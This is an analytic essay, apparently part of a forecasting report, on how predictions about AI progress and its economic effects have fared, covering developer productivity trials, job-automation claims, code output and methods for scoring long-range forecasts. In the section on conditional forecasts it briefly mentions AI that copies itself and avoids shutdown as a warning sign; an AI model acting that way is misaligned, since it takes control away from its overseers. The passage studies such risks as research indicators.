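More recently, reinforcement learning has favoured coding and mathematics over work such as picking a research direction. Newsroom America notes that success in such work may be hard to define or take a long time to see. *METR Time Horizons* connects reinforcement learning with an increase in the yearly growth of time horizons, from a factor of about 3 before 2024 to about 10. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a sizeable share of computing power. Growth had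 not slowed by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing by a factor of about 10 a year.

This explanation is weak because almost any surprise can be attributed to a new method afterwards. Forecasters can't know which method will come next or which tasks it will suit, but they can allow for a new method by giving more probability to high scores. Hypermind's forecasters failed to do this when they nearly ruled out a score of 20% on MATH.

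### Forecasts that start out of date

Some forecasts were out of date from the start. Some answers in the 2022 survey did not account for what AI could already do, and many Metaculus users had not revisited their dates for the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's panellists saw a baseline of 1.5 hours in April because METR had not yet published its result for a stronger model. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and can publish the result much later.

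If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month-old baseline is only 56% of the current figure, so a forecaster who applies the right growth rate to it will still end up 44% too low. An outdated baseline can therefore account for much of the error in forecasts a few months ahead, but it explains little of the error in the Olympiad forecasts, where participants had to predict three years of progress.

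## How forecasts of AI's economic effects turned out

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects either lack a clear outcome or are not yet due. In a rare exception, METR ran a randomised trial with software developers in early 2025 and asked experts to predict the result before anyone knew it.

### Expert forecasts against an experiment

The trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and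 reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

Becker and colleagues also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
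| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so all three groups got the direction wrong. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and using it throughout the trial barely changed their minds.

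AI probably slowed the developers down partly because they already knew the code well. The projects averaged more than a million lines and had unwritten conventions that the models did not pick up. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The experts knew about these conditions when they made their forecasts, so the conditions do not excuse them. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56% on coding tasks written for the purpose. Both groups of experts predicted almost exactly the midpoint, 38.5%, so they may have relied on those experiments and made little allowance for the harder setting. Since all 88 experts were forecasting the same quantity, this counts as one large error.

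### METR's later results

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. If AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 25% overall. But if developers held back 40% of the tasks where AI helps, the experiment would show a saving of only 19%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,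 which may have put off more people.

AI therefore probably speeds up experienced developers now. The experts' forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025. A company that had budgeted for a 39% saving that spring would have been badly wrong.

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI. Their median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 times for March 2027. Nobody can check the forecast yet, and the other two figures are respondents' own estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

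Another solution is to compare two AI models. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants spent up to eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can show that newer models help more on a well-defined task, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

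### Public predictions about jobs

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, which became the best-known number in the debate about AI and jobs. Coelli and Borland (2019) describe the method in *Behind the headline number*. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts considered 70 occupations and judged that computers could do every task in 37 of them, including accounting. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to link these judgements to nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity and persuasion, and to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They classed all jobs in occupations with a probability of 70% or more as high risk.

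Frey and Osborne estimated the share of jobs exposed to automation. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and that their estimate covered "some unspecified number of years". Elsewhere they suggested a decade or two, and many readers took the figure as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear within that time.

That forecast looks wrong so far, although the two decades do not end until 2033. The think tank ITIF (2022) reported that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation it lists as most at risk, had grown by 16.4% by the end of 2021.

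The risk scores could still be useful for ranking occupations. ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's score and its job losses, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in losses. Coelli and Borland found that from 2013 to 2018 the scores added nothing to the older practice of separating routine from non-routine work. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found weaker employment from 2019 to 2024 in high- and moderate-risk occupations than in low-risk ones. But occupations whose tasks suit today's AI chatbots gained jobs overall. Those years also include the pandemic, so the comparison is weak evidence about automation.

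Geoffrey Hinton was largely right about AI reading medical images, but his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, because they are still in demand. 快科技's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), a Chinese-language article about a medical-imaging model from Alibaba, dates his remark to November 2016, so his outer limit of ten years ended only recently, in November 2026. The staff who take the scans are also in high demand. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of these staff than a labour market of its size would normally have.

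Dario Amodei of Anthropic made more precise claims in March 2025, when he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline was September 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on its use. Even there, the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose fastest after November 2025 and reached about 90% only around April 2026. The 90% prediction was therefore wrong for code in general at its deadline, and about seven months early for this company, if the labels are reasonably accurate about who wrote the code.

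Amodei's suggestion that unemployment could reach 10–20% by 2030 also has a number and a date, but "could" allows for any outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) quotes another version, a warning of "an oncoming white collar bloodbath", which has neither a number nor a date.

| Prediction | Deadline | Grade by its wording |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of US jobs at high risk | None stated consistently | Cannot be graded; wrong so far as a forecast of job losses |
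| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | November 2026 | Largely right on reading images, wrong on the whole job |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen, but "may" protects it |
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | 2030 | Not yet due |

### Hours, employees and firms

Forecasts of adoption are easier to grade than forecasts of job losses if the data measure the same thing as the forecast. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP's panel expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The newest large surveys count people or firms instead of hours. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026)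 reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

Gallup's 53% and the Census Bureau's 25% are compatible. The Census Bureau's figure is a share of businesses, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Because most firms are small, the quarter that use AI could employ more than half of all workers. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing. Neither figure measures how much of the working day involves AI.

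A rough conversion to hours is possible with some assumptions. Suppose AI helps daily users for a quarter of their hours and the other 37% of employees who use it for 2% of theirs. The share of all hours is then

0.16 × 0.25 + 0.37 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. If the two groups instead use AI for 50% and 5% of their hours, the share is about 10%. To reach 18% by mid-2030, the share would have to double every two years from the lower figure, or about every four and a half years from the higher one. Either pace is plausible, so the experts' median still looks reasonable.

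Agents make it harder to define an "assisted" hour of work. Some developers in METR's second experiment worked on something else while an agent finished a task, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. LEAP's judges may have to decide whether an hour counts as assisted if the employee spent it in a meeting while an agent wrote code.

Programmers use AI far more than other workers do. In a survey cited by He et al., more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026, over four times Gallup's figure for all employees. Software is therefore the best place to look for early economic effects, but results there may not apply to other kinds of work.

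### More code, but not much more software

Software companies are producing more code, but if AI's growing abilities translated directly into output, they should also be producing far more software. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer within 12 months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

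AI does not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, though two other methods gave smaller effects. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old and complicated projects.

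Reviewers also had more code to review, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, so there is no sign yet of a fall in quality. The researchers point out that none of their checks measures how valuable the added code is.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further towards the customer. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, activity rose as follows:

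| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

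Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

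where *Y* is finished software, *X* is code and *H* is human effort at the later stages. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Raising *X* to 2.8 raises *Y* to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. But if AI also doubled the capacity of the later stages, *Y* would reach 2.27.

Small gains so far are therefore weak evidence that gains will stay small. A model that only writes code better would add little, but one that can reliably review and release software could add a great deal. In their study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton also found a bottleneck in code review, with agents leading to longer reviews and more requests for revisions. This bottleneck may not last, since the company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI.

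AI laboratories show a similar gap between activity and results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. All these estimates are far below the eightfold increase in merged code, although the code and model comparisons cover different periods.

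### Why productivity statistics lag

Economists saw the same gap with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Research has found that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only when firms also reorganised.

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall at first. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and their firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics do not count the redesign as output. If all 100 workers can then make 15% more, output rises to 115 units the following year, a gain that an assessment after one year would miss.

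The company with the doubling target had a milder version of this delay. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the later gain came as they used it more. The company took ten months to reach the target, even though its developers had generous access to the best tools.

The history of computers is a reason to be patient with forecasts of an AI boom, but forecasters can also use it to excuse a bad forecast, since they can always say that the boom is still on its way. A forecast that allows for a delay should therefore state how long the delay will last and what should change first.

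### What national statistics can settle

Even without a delay, national productivity figures are too noisy to separate most of the published forecasts. Take Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year and the 0.6 at the top of the OECD economists' range. Suppose growth varies from year to year by about one percentage point for other reasons, and that economists know exactly what it would have been without AI. With the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, the number of years needed to tell the two estimates apart is

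[(1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / (0.6 − 0.07)]² ≈ 28

It would still take more than five years to distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from 1.3 points, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. In practice both comparisons would take longer, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. National data can quickly test only the most extreme claims, such as a jump of ten percentage points in annual growth, which would be obvious within a year.

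Employment figures are also hard to interpret because job losses can have several causes at once. According to Broady and colleagues, US employers announced about 300,000 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, as technology companies increased their spending on AI. In March, Oracle began layoffs that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees while it invested more in data centres. If a company dismisses people to pay for AI equipment, they lose their jobs because of AI even if it cannot do their work. Such losses would count towards a forecast that AI will eliminate jobs, but not towards one that AI will replace workers. Official employment figures do not separate the two kinds of loss.

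## Claims that cannot be tested in time

Economists can eventually check forecasts of growth and employment against published figures, even if those figures are noisy. For some claims about AI, no such figure will ever exist, or one will be published only after people have made the decisions that depended on it. Researchers have therefore devised substitutes for the missing outcomes and looked for earlier events that might show which long-range forecasts to believe.

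### Why some forecasts never get a score

The most common obstacle is a distant resolution date. A prize payable in 2100 gives today's forecasters little reason to work hard, and the answer will come too late to guide a decision.

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction if extinction happens, which distorts both the record of accuracy and forecasters' incentives. A forecaster who reports a probability *p* of extinction can receive a Brier score only if it does not happen, and that score is *p*². Lower scores are better, so the best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, tied most of the prize money to things other than extinction forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists these as persuasive arguments, forecasts of steps on the way to extinction (such as a limited nuclear exchange)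 and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts.

Other claims depend on terms that people understand differently, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). One XPT question avoids defining AGI by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both figures depend partly on how readily Bostrom would call a system AGI.

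Very small probabilities are hard to check even when the event is clearly defined and near. Events with a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance both usually don't happen, and it takes about 300 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% event even once. A few uneventful years also provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe over many decades. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance between 2023 and 2100, another gives it 0.12%, and both spread the risk evenly over those years. Seven years without a catastrophe would favour the second forecast by only 1.02 to 1.

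### Questions that share a cause

Asking more questions usually makes up for how little each one shows, but not if the same cause decides many of them. If a forecaster's errors on *n* questions each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

For independent questions it would be *σ*²/*n*. The *n* correlated questions therefore carry as much information as

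*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. With an average correlation of 0.3, they would be worth 38/12.1, or about three independent questions.

| Average correlation | 38 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from Telling the Future, estimates that it takes on the order of 100 unique questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Correlated questions are equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent ones, where *r* is their average correlation. If *r* is 0.05, that limit is 20, so no number of questions will be enough.

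The 0.3 is illustrative. It is probably too high for the XPT as a whole, which included questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and may be too low for the AI questions alone. The problem is smaller when comparing two forecasters, because a surprise that worsens both scores equally cancels out. But it does not cancel out if they disagreed about the common cause, such as how fast language models would improve, and that disagreement is usually the reason for comparing them.

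### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into teams and pay each person for how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the incentive in *Reciprocal Scoring* with three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match.

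Any of the three answers could win if every forecaster gave it. But if the forecasters know that one of them, Anna, always does the modelling, and that anyone else who did it would get the same result, the other two can win only by doing the modelling too. In practice, the organisers rely on forecasters' track records to persuade each team that the other is serious.

Several things can still go wrong:

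- Forecasters who think the other team is biased gain by copying the bias.
- Someone with private information gains by ignoring it. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).
- People may be lazy if they expect others to be.
- Friends on opposite teams can agree on their answers in advance.

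Shared public information can also pull forecasts towards the base rate when forecasters try to match each other. Suppose the base rate for an event is 10% and a forecaster's own research points to 30%. If the forecaster weights the two equally, their honest estimate is 20%. They should expect other people's research to point to about 20% on average. With the same weighting, those people's honest estimates would average about 15%, so a forecaster who cares only about matching them will report 15%. If everyone reasons this way, the forecasts move back towards 10% and lose the information from the research. The model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this by assuming that forecasters have no common starting point and care at least a little about the truth. The first assumption is doubtful for AI's effect on economic growth, because everybody knows the historical rate.

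Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to compete for prizes under reciprocal scoring, to compete under Brier scoring, or to enter a lottery that ignored accuracy. The reciprocal group had to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, who also made forecasts for the study. The scores below are medians, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better:

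| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on central forecasts (*p* = 0.40) and slightly worse on the five percentiles (*p* = 0.03). The groups scored by these two methods both beat the lottery group on both measures, which is good evidence that the prospect of matching skilled forecasters makes people try harder. The results are weak evidence about questions for 2050, because a panel of superforecasters has no comparable record on such questions.

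In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many US deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. This agreement did not show that they were right, because they also shared a large error. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. In a later anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average they put the difference at only 15%.

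### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty without appointing anyone as the standard. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. Each answer then earns

ln(actual share of respondents / predicted share)

plus a reward for predicting the shares well. Suppose 30% of experts say that AI will do most scientific research by 2050, and the group had predicted that 20% would say so. A "yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and a "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13.

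The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes "yes" expects that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so they expect to gain by giving it. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people answer online surveys more honestly.

The mathematical proof assumes a large group of people who would agree if they all had the same information, but experts on AI risk often seem to disagree for deeper reasons than a difference in information. The method also can't detect a mistake that most respondents sincerely believe.

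### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later, better-informed forecaster as the stand-in for the truth. People report probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report the market closes with some fixed probability. If the last report is *q*, everyone except a few people near the end receives a score of

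*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

for their own report *p*. If the last report is 80%, for example, someone who said 80% scores −0.50, someone who said 50% scores −0.69, and someone who said 95% scores −0.64.

When forecasts are scored against the last report, a forecaster who thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true does best to report 60%, provided later forecasters are honest. She can't predict whether later information will push the last report up or down, so its expected value is also 60%. This reasoning fails if people expect later reports to follow a rumour or a fashion, because they can then expect a better score by following it too.

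*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that ordinary markets would work if traders were paid according to the final prices, because a share would be worth only what the next trader would pay for it, as in a bubble. The review also explains why one apparent success is not evidence for this method. Researchers set up a market on whether published studies would replicate, and its prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real outcomes, so they had the usual reason to predict them.

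### Asking a panel whether AGI has arrived

With intersubjective resolution, the organisers settle a question by what a panel says later. LEAP's question about AGI, for example, depends on when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The likely year, if it happens, was 2047 for the median superforecaster and 2050 for the median expert.

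The panel will have to use judgement because nobody measures AI on all the work covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The definition requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. A panel can weigh patchy evidence about thousands of occupations, which a mechanical rule could not do, but its members can also disagree about a single hard-to-automate occupation.

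Forecasters have to predict the panel as well as AI. If someone thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that there is a 5% chance of a false alarm otherwise, the answer should be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 65%

LEAP is also a three-year series of surveys, so someone would have to maintain or replace its panel to settle the question in 2047. New members might apply a different standard. Until a panel votes, no one can test whether people forecast such verdicts well.

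### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match at the end of 2030. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, with the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

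A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, argued that the survey's answers were not probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario would answer 30%, and so would someone who is 99% sure. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

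Nor can anyone work backwards from the expected share to a probability. Suppose Dana gives rapid progress a 40% chance and thinks that 70% of the panel would recognise it, while 10% would choose "rapid" even if progress were slower. Eli gives it only a 25% chance but expects a unanimous panel if it happens, and 12% otherwise. Both should expect the same share:

Dana: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 34%

Eli: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 34%

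This assumes that LEAP penalises squared errors. If it penalised absolute errors instead, their best answers would be 10% and 12%. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the whole panel would choose the scenario that came true.

One of the LEAP report's authors defended the question in a reply, arguing that asking about the panel's future choice lets the organisers reward accuracy and draws on the wisdom of crowds. The author agreed that the report should have said respondents were choosing the *best-matching* scenario, but at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. By 2 December the Institute had corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

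The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but nobody knows how respondents understood the question. The scenarios ran to several pages, and some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the 23% is a rough sign of opinion. The later survey of economists, which produced the 14% figure for rapid progress, asked for the probability that a panel would choose each scenario. That wording removes the confusion between shares and probabilities, though respondents still had to predict what the panel would choose.

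The post originally objected that LEAP offered only three scenarios, and that even the slow one assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI does some freelance software jobs, loads dishwashers and makes songs as good as a major label's. No scenario described the view that AI would stall, and the label "slow" may have made fast progress seem normal. The post notes that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, although that question sets a higher standard than the slow scenario does.

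The LEAP author replied that "best match" also covers slower and faster futures, that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. AI has probably since met the slow scenario's standard for software, so that part of the scenario no longer looks too ambitious. The objection to the design still stands, because measuring how much the options influenced the answers would require a second version of the question that included a scenario of little or no progress.

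The post cites the Institute's earlier survey as evidence that wording matters. In that survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples. The LEAP author replied, reasonably, that this reflects the difficulty of stating very small probabilities. Wording is unlikely to have such a large effect on a figure like 23%.

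### Near events as signs of distant ones

Conditional forecasts can connect a claim about 2100 to something people will observe by 2030. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, thinks a certain warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing, and would raise the 20% to 40% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower it if the sign does not appear, to

(0.20 − 0.3 × 0.40) / 0.7 ≈ 11%

A sign is useful if it would change people's minds a good deal and could plausibly either appear or not. Someone who is almost certain that a sign will appear learns almost nothing from seeing it.

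The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts to build "conditional trees" of such questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. The study's ultimate question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus users can forecast that question and the four nearer events that the study found most informative. They can also forecast how likely the ultimate outcome would be if each event did or did not happen. These forecasts show what people say they would learn from an event, but they can't show that the event actually predicts extinction.

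Most of the signs found so far would also settle little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that one of the top questions would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

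AI's near-term economic effects and many milestones in its abilities were not strong indicators of catastrophe for either group. Both already expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (median probability 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts), but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both saw a substantial chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years (40% among the worried experts and 30% among the sceptics). Rapid AI progress in 2026 is therefore unlikely to settle the argument about catastrophe.

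Combining several signs may not help much either. The Institute did not ask how the signs were correlated, and if AI turns out to seek power, it can probably also copy itself. If the signs share a cause, five of them could close much less than 25% of the gap.

### The pilot on automated AI research

A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a sign that worked better, though for a question that resolves sooner. Eight experts in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. Progress meant growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The threshold would be met if effective compute grew by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

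The participants then assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. These were the median probabilities:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration if AI is better at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The gap between superforecasters and experts on acceleration shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Both groups would have learned little from AI succeeding at day-long research tasks, since many forecasters already expected this by 2027. Some superforecasters also remained much more sceptical than the experts when told to assume that a panel had agreed AI could replace human researchers.

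The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised the experts' and superforecasters' estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that the gap remained. Judging by their written explanations, the groups may have differed because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to transform energy use, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such a transformation.

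The pilot had 18 participants, who disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so one person could shift a median considerably. METR calls the results suggestive. The pilot does identify month-long research projects as worth measuring, because a clear result might bring the two groups' forecasts of AI progress together, but it gives little reason to expect the groups to agree about the consequences.

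### Does short-run accuracy identify whom to believe?

The XPT is the best test so far of whether people who forecast the next few years well also agree about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the accurate forecasters had agreed, planners would have had a reason to adopt their view.

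Skill may still matter, because it is hard to measure with so few questions. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 participants, the usual tests can barely detect a correlation of that size. The result does rule out a strong link, but planners still have no track record that favours either side.

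The result was clearer for participants' ability to predict each other's views. Those who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Their low estimates might reflect better judgement, but they could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone with a fairly typical view would then guess the others' views well without being better informed about AI.

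### Four months of argument

The XPT's organisers also paid participants to persuade each other. The median expert still ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their general outlook influenced their estimates as well as the evidence on each subject.

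Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when a bad score was less likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

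But a lack of convergence is not by itself a sign of bias. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25%, and both agree that a piece of evidence is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The sceptic should move to 0.3% and the expert to 50%, which doubles the gap between them.

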